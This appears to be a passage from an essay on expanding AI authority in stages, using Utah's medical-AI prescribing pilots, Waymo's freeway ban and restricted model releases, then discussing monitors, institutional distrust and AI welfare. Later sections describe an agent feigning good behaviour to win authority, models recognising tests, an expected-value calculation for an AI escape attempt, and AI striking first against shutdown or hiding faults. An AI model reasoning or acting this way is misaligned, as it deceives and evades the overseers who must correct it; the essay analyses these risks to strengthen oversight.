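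| Doctors review a sample | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Random cases each month |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | 95% | Over 98%, then over 99% |

Before each move to a new stage, Nolla must also have had no serious adverse events and have written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

These thresholds would catch a bad system quickly, but meeting them is weak evidence that a system is very safe. By the rule of three, no serious events in 100 patients is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, and none in 500 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%. Nolla's pilot is acceptable mainly because acne treatment is low-risk. The AI also chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*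 (2026). This list protects patients however the model behaves. The state can use the pilot's record to judge whether less of doctors' time is needed.

In an older pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, rising to 97% after a second doctor's review. Doctors considered only 69% of its referrals to a doctor appropriate, because the system is deliberately cautious. Only the 97% figure would meet Nolla's threshold, and neither would meet Legion's, so whether a system advances can depend on the rule for counting disagreements. Fierce Healthcare notes that the figures for the first five months rest on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians.

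After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Disagreements between the AI and doctors ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Doctors still had to authorise every request. The office said it was too early for firm conclusions.

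In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. This is a good objection to both the pilot and its measurements. A doctor who checks only whether a renewal matches the old prescription may agree with the AI every time, even if the treatment is outdated, and a few months without serious incidents can't rule out a harm that takes years to appear. The state replied the next day that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety in the first phase before it could enter the second (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

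### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo's driverless cars have a far longer record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough for a record of this size to be convincing.

Deaths are much rarer. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches the average American driver, who has about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Prior confidence would again reduce the distance needed. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than the average driver would need only 69 million miles. Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but the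 calculation holds only if none of those miles involved a death and the system stayed the same throughout.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

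The average can be good despite the bad behaviour at the closure, because closed freeways make up a tiny share of all driving. People who want to widen a system's authority should therefore check how it has performed in the situations that the new authority will bring, which a large total doesn't show.

The case also shows staged authority working as its supporters intend. California withdrew one permission after a near miss and left the others in place. It could do this because it still had authority over the cars, the problem was visible, and the first failures happened to hurt nobody. Regulators of a system that could do catastrophic harm might not get a harmless warning first.

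### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

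The general public got a different model from the one the selected organisations had tried, with a different set of barriers. Two months of restricted use could give defenders a head start and Anthropic some experience, but the wider release depended on safeguards at least as much as on trust built through the model's good record in contained use. The less restricted Mythos 5 still went only to approved users.

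DeBardeleben notes that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported low levels of misaligned behaviour but warned that the models' hacking ability could do serious damage without safeguards. The US government later barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both for everyone. When the restriction ended, Fable 5 returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations. DeBardeleben takes this to show that neither the company nor the government considered a favourable alignment assessment sufficient.

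Mythos 5 committed misconduct in the AI Security Institute's July test, where it had fewer safeguards and open internet access. This is compatible with a good record among approved users, but it shows how poorly such a record may predict what the same model will do under other conditions.

### When the limits loosen

An AI system's good conduct under restriction is weaker evidence of how it will behave without the restriction if the restriction limited its opportunities to misbehave. Nolla's AI produces a prescription in the same way whether a doctor checks it before or after the patient receives it. Nobody has suggested that it behaves better when a doctor is checking, so the first 100 cases are a fair guide to the next 400, provided the patients are similar. The supercomputer agent has a clean record of reading logs, but this is partly because it lacked the opportunity to misbehave.

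An AI can also have a good safety record because of its monitor. Suppose the warehouse robot from the Simplex example goes a year without hitting a wall, but only because the monitor stopped it 1,000 times. An engineer who counted only collisions might remove the monitor, even though the robot isn't safe without it. The record should therefore include what the AI tried to do as well as what happened.

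Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. They prove that if a log records only the total number of failures, without separating the two kinds, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also note that a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. To judge that, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using a model of how other drivers would have reacted.

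A capable agent raises a harder problem, since it may behave well because it knows about the restrictions. If it expects a year of good behaviour to bring it more authority, it would behave well for that year whether it was trustworthy or hostile and patient, and more months of the same evidence wouldn't show which it was. Developers can make checks unpredictable, plant opportunities to misbehave and look inside the model for signs of deception, but models' ability to recognise tests limits the first two methods, and the third is still immature. Where deception is a serious possibility, a good record supports using the agent more within its limits much better than it supports removing those limits.

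### Rare disasters, business pressure and tired reviewers

When developers expand an AI system's authority one permission at a time, a surprise in a new situation is likely to be small and its cause easy to find. This approach fails for actions that can't be tried on a small scale. A developer can let an agent spend $10 before it spends $10,000, but can't let a system release part of a dangerous virus. A clean record is also weak evidence that a system won't cause a rare catastrophe, because the record will almost certainly be clean until the catastrophe happens. Developers should therefore keep the safeguards on irreversible, high-stakes actions unless they have evidence from something other than past use that the system can be trusted with them.

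Commercial pressure pushes towards giving AI systems wider authority, whatever their record. Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month, which leaves little money for doctors. The Utah Medical Licensing Board complained that the state had gone ahead with Doctronic without consulting it and had let financial motives override patients' safety. In October 2026 the state approved three more pilots that could lead to care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

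The usual safeguard is to fix the thresholds in advance and let someone outside the company decide whether it may advance. Utah does both, and Legion's permission runs out after 12 months unless the state acts. Utah also leaves patients' legal remedies intact, so a company that advances too soon may still have to pay for the harm. But the office that judges the pilots also exists to help companies deploy new AI, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once had to promote the reactors it regulated. A decision by people with no stake in the programme's success would be more reassuring.

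Success can also weaken the review meant to measure it. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that Utah's stages make human review "episodic rather than continuous". A 10% sample is good at finding common errors but will often miss rare ones. If the AI writes one harmful prescription, the sample has a 90% chance of missing it. The AI would have to write 22 such prescriptions for the sample to have a 90% chance of including at least one.

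Continuous review has its own weakness, because a doctor who has approved 200 sensible prescriptions may approve the next without reading it. If that becomes a habit, the doctor's agreement rate rises to 100%, and oversight may be loosened because of a high rate that actually reflects poor review. Nolla's use of two doctors who decide independently helps. A pilot could also measure reviewers' attention by inserting wrong prescriptions, with a block to stop them reaching patients, much as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice.

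Utah is considering a legal definition of "meaningful review" for medical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language from 24 November that would require a licensed clinician to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. The draft lists five practices that don't count as meaningful review. It also treats a system that diagnoses or prescribes without such review as autonomous, whatever the company calls it. The definition can't ensure that clinicians pay attention, but it would stop companies from describing perfunctory approval as supervision.

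### Trust built on distrust

Even if staged authority succeeds, the result may not deserve to be called trust. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka, in *Trust* (1999), argued that democracies create trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers are all designed on the assumption that officials may abuse their positions. Citizens can trust officials because these checks make abuse risky and easier to correct. Sztompka added that the checks should stay mostly in the background, since constant intervention would suggest that abuse is widespread.

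In *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust* (1998), the criminologist John Braithwaite made the related argument that institutions should plan for betrayal while the people in them treat one another as trustworthy in daily dealings. He had some evidence that this works. He and Toni Makkai studied Australian nursing homes and found that compliance with the rules improved after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had trusted them.

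Johann Laux applies the idea to AI in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He argues that institutions should also distrust the people who oversee an AI system, because they may be incompetent or have reasons to ignore problems. Overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve fixed terms, make important decisions jointly and answer to courts. In Utah, this would mean that someone also checks the work of the doctors overseeing the AI.

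Helen Nissenbaum was less hopeful about the internet in *Securing Trust Online* (2001). She argued that security works by removing vulnerability, so it replaces trust instead of producing it, contrary to engineers' promises that passwords, identity checks and surveillance would make people trust the internet. Security also tends to guard against outsiders and does little about misconduct by the organisations that run the system.

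The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Sztompka's officials still have real discretion, whereas Nissenbaum describes security that leaves none. Both positions apply to Nolla's pilot. In the first stage, two doctors approve every prescription, so the patient doesn't need to trust the AI. In the last stage, a patient whose case is outside the reviewed sample depends on the AI. Containment can provide evidence for trusting the system, but nobody has to trust it until somebody loosens the checks.

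Sztompka's mechanism also works through people's knowledge that they could lose office or reputation, so it applies to Nolla's managers and doctors but hardly at all to its model. Braithwaite's nursing home managers responded to being trusted, but there is no good evidence that a language model would. Institutions built on distrust are therefore more likely to produce trust in the people and companies around an AI system than in the system itself, though trust in those people and companies may be enough for a patient.

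### Could containment wrong the AI?

The discussion so far has not considered whether containment could harm the AI itself. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that safety measures include confining, watching, deceiving and altering AI systems, all of which would need justification if people did them to humans or animals. They argue that if AI systems might have morally important interests, there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and treating AI well. Staged authority is open to this objection because planting opportunities to misbehave deceives the AI.

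Nobody knows whether any current system has interests, and people could die if developers dropped effective barriers on the chance that one does. Withholding a file from a model is also a much smaller imposition than locking up an animal that wants to leave. Containment may even be the gentler approach, since it can leave a model's aims alone, while the trust-first view gives developers a reason to retrain the model until its aims suit them.

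Long, Sebo and Sims recommend looking for measures that serve both AI safety and AI welfare. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations and promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models after retiring them. Preserving the weights makes shutdown less final, and neither measure gives a model much new power.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an AI system has reason to strike first if its aims differ from ours and it expects people to shut it down or retrain it. People who foresee this have reason to act before it does. They propose giving such systems basic legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that each side would gain from continued trade and have something to lose from conflict.

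Suppose an escape would be worth 100 to an AI agent and has a 10% chance of success, while staying put is worth nothing. An attempt is worth 10 on average, so the agent should try. If peaceful trade were worth 15, the agent would do better to stay. But if the barriers weakened and the chance of success rose to 20%, an attempt would be worth 20 and the agreement would break down. Legal rights that allow such trade could therefore strengthen containment, but they couldn't replace it.

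Rights to own property and hire people would also weaken containment in one respect, because they would give an agent many more ways to affect the world. DeBardeleben's doubts about giving an agent a stake in its own survival apply here too, since the agent might hide its faults to protect what it owns. Nobody can confirm the aims of present systems, and granting them such rights would greatly increase their authority with almost no record to justify it.
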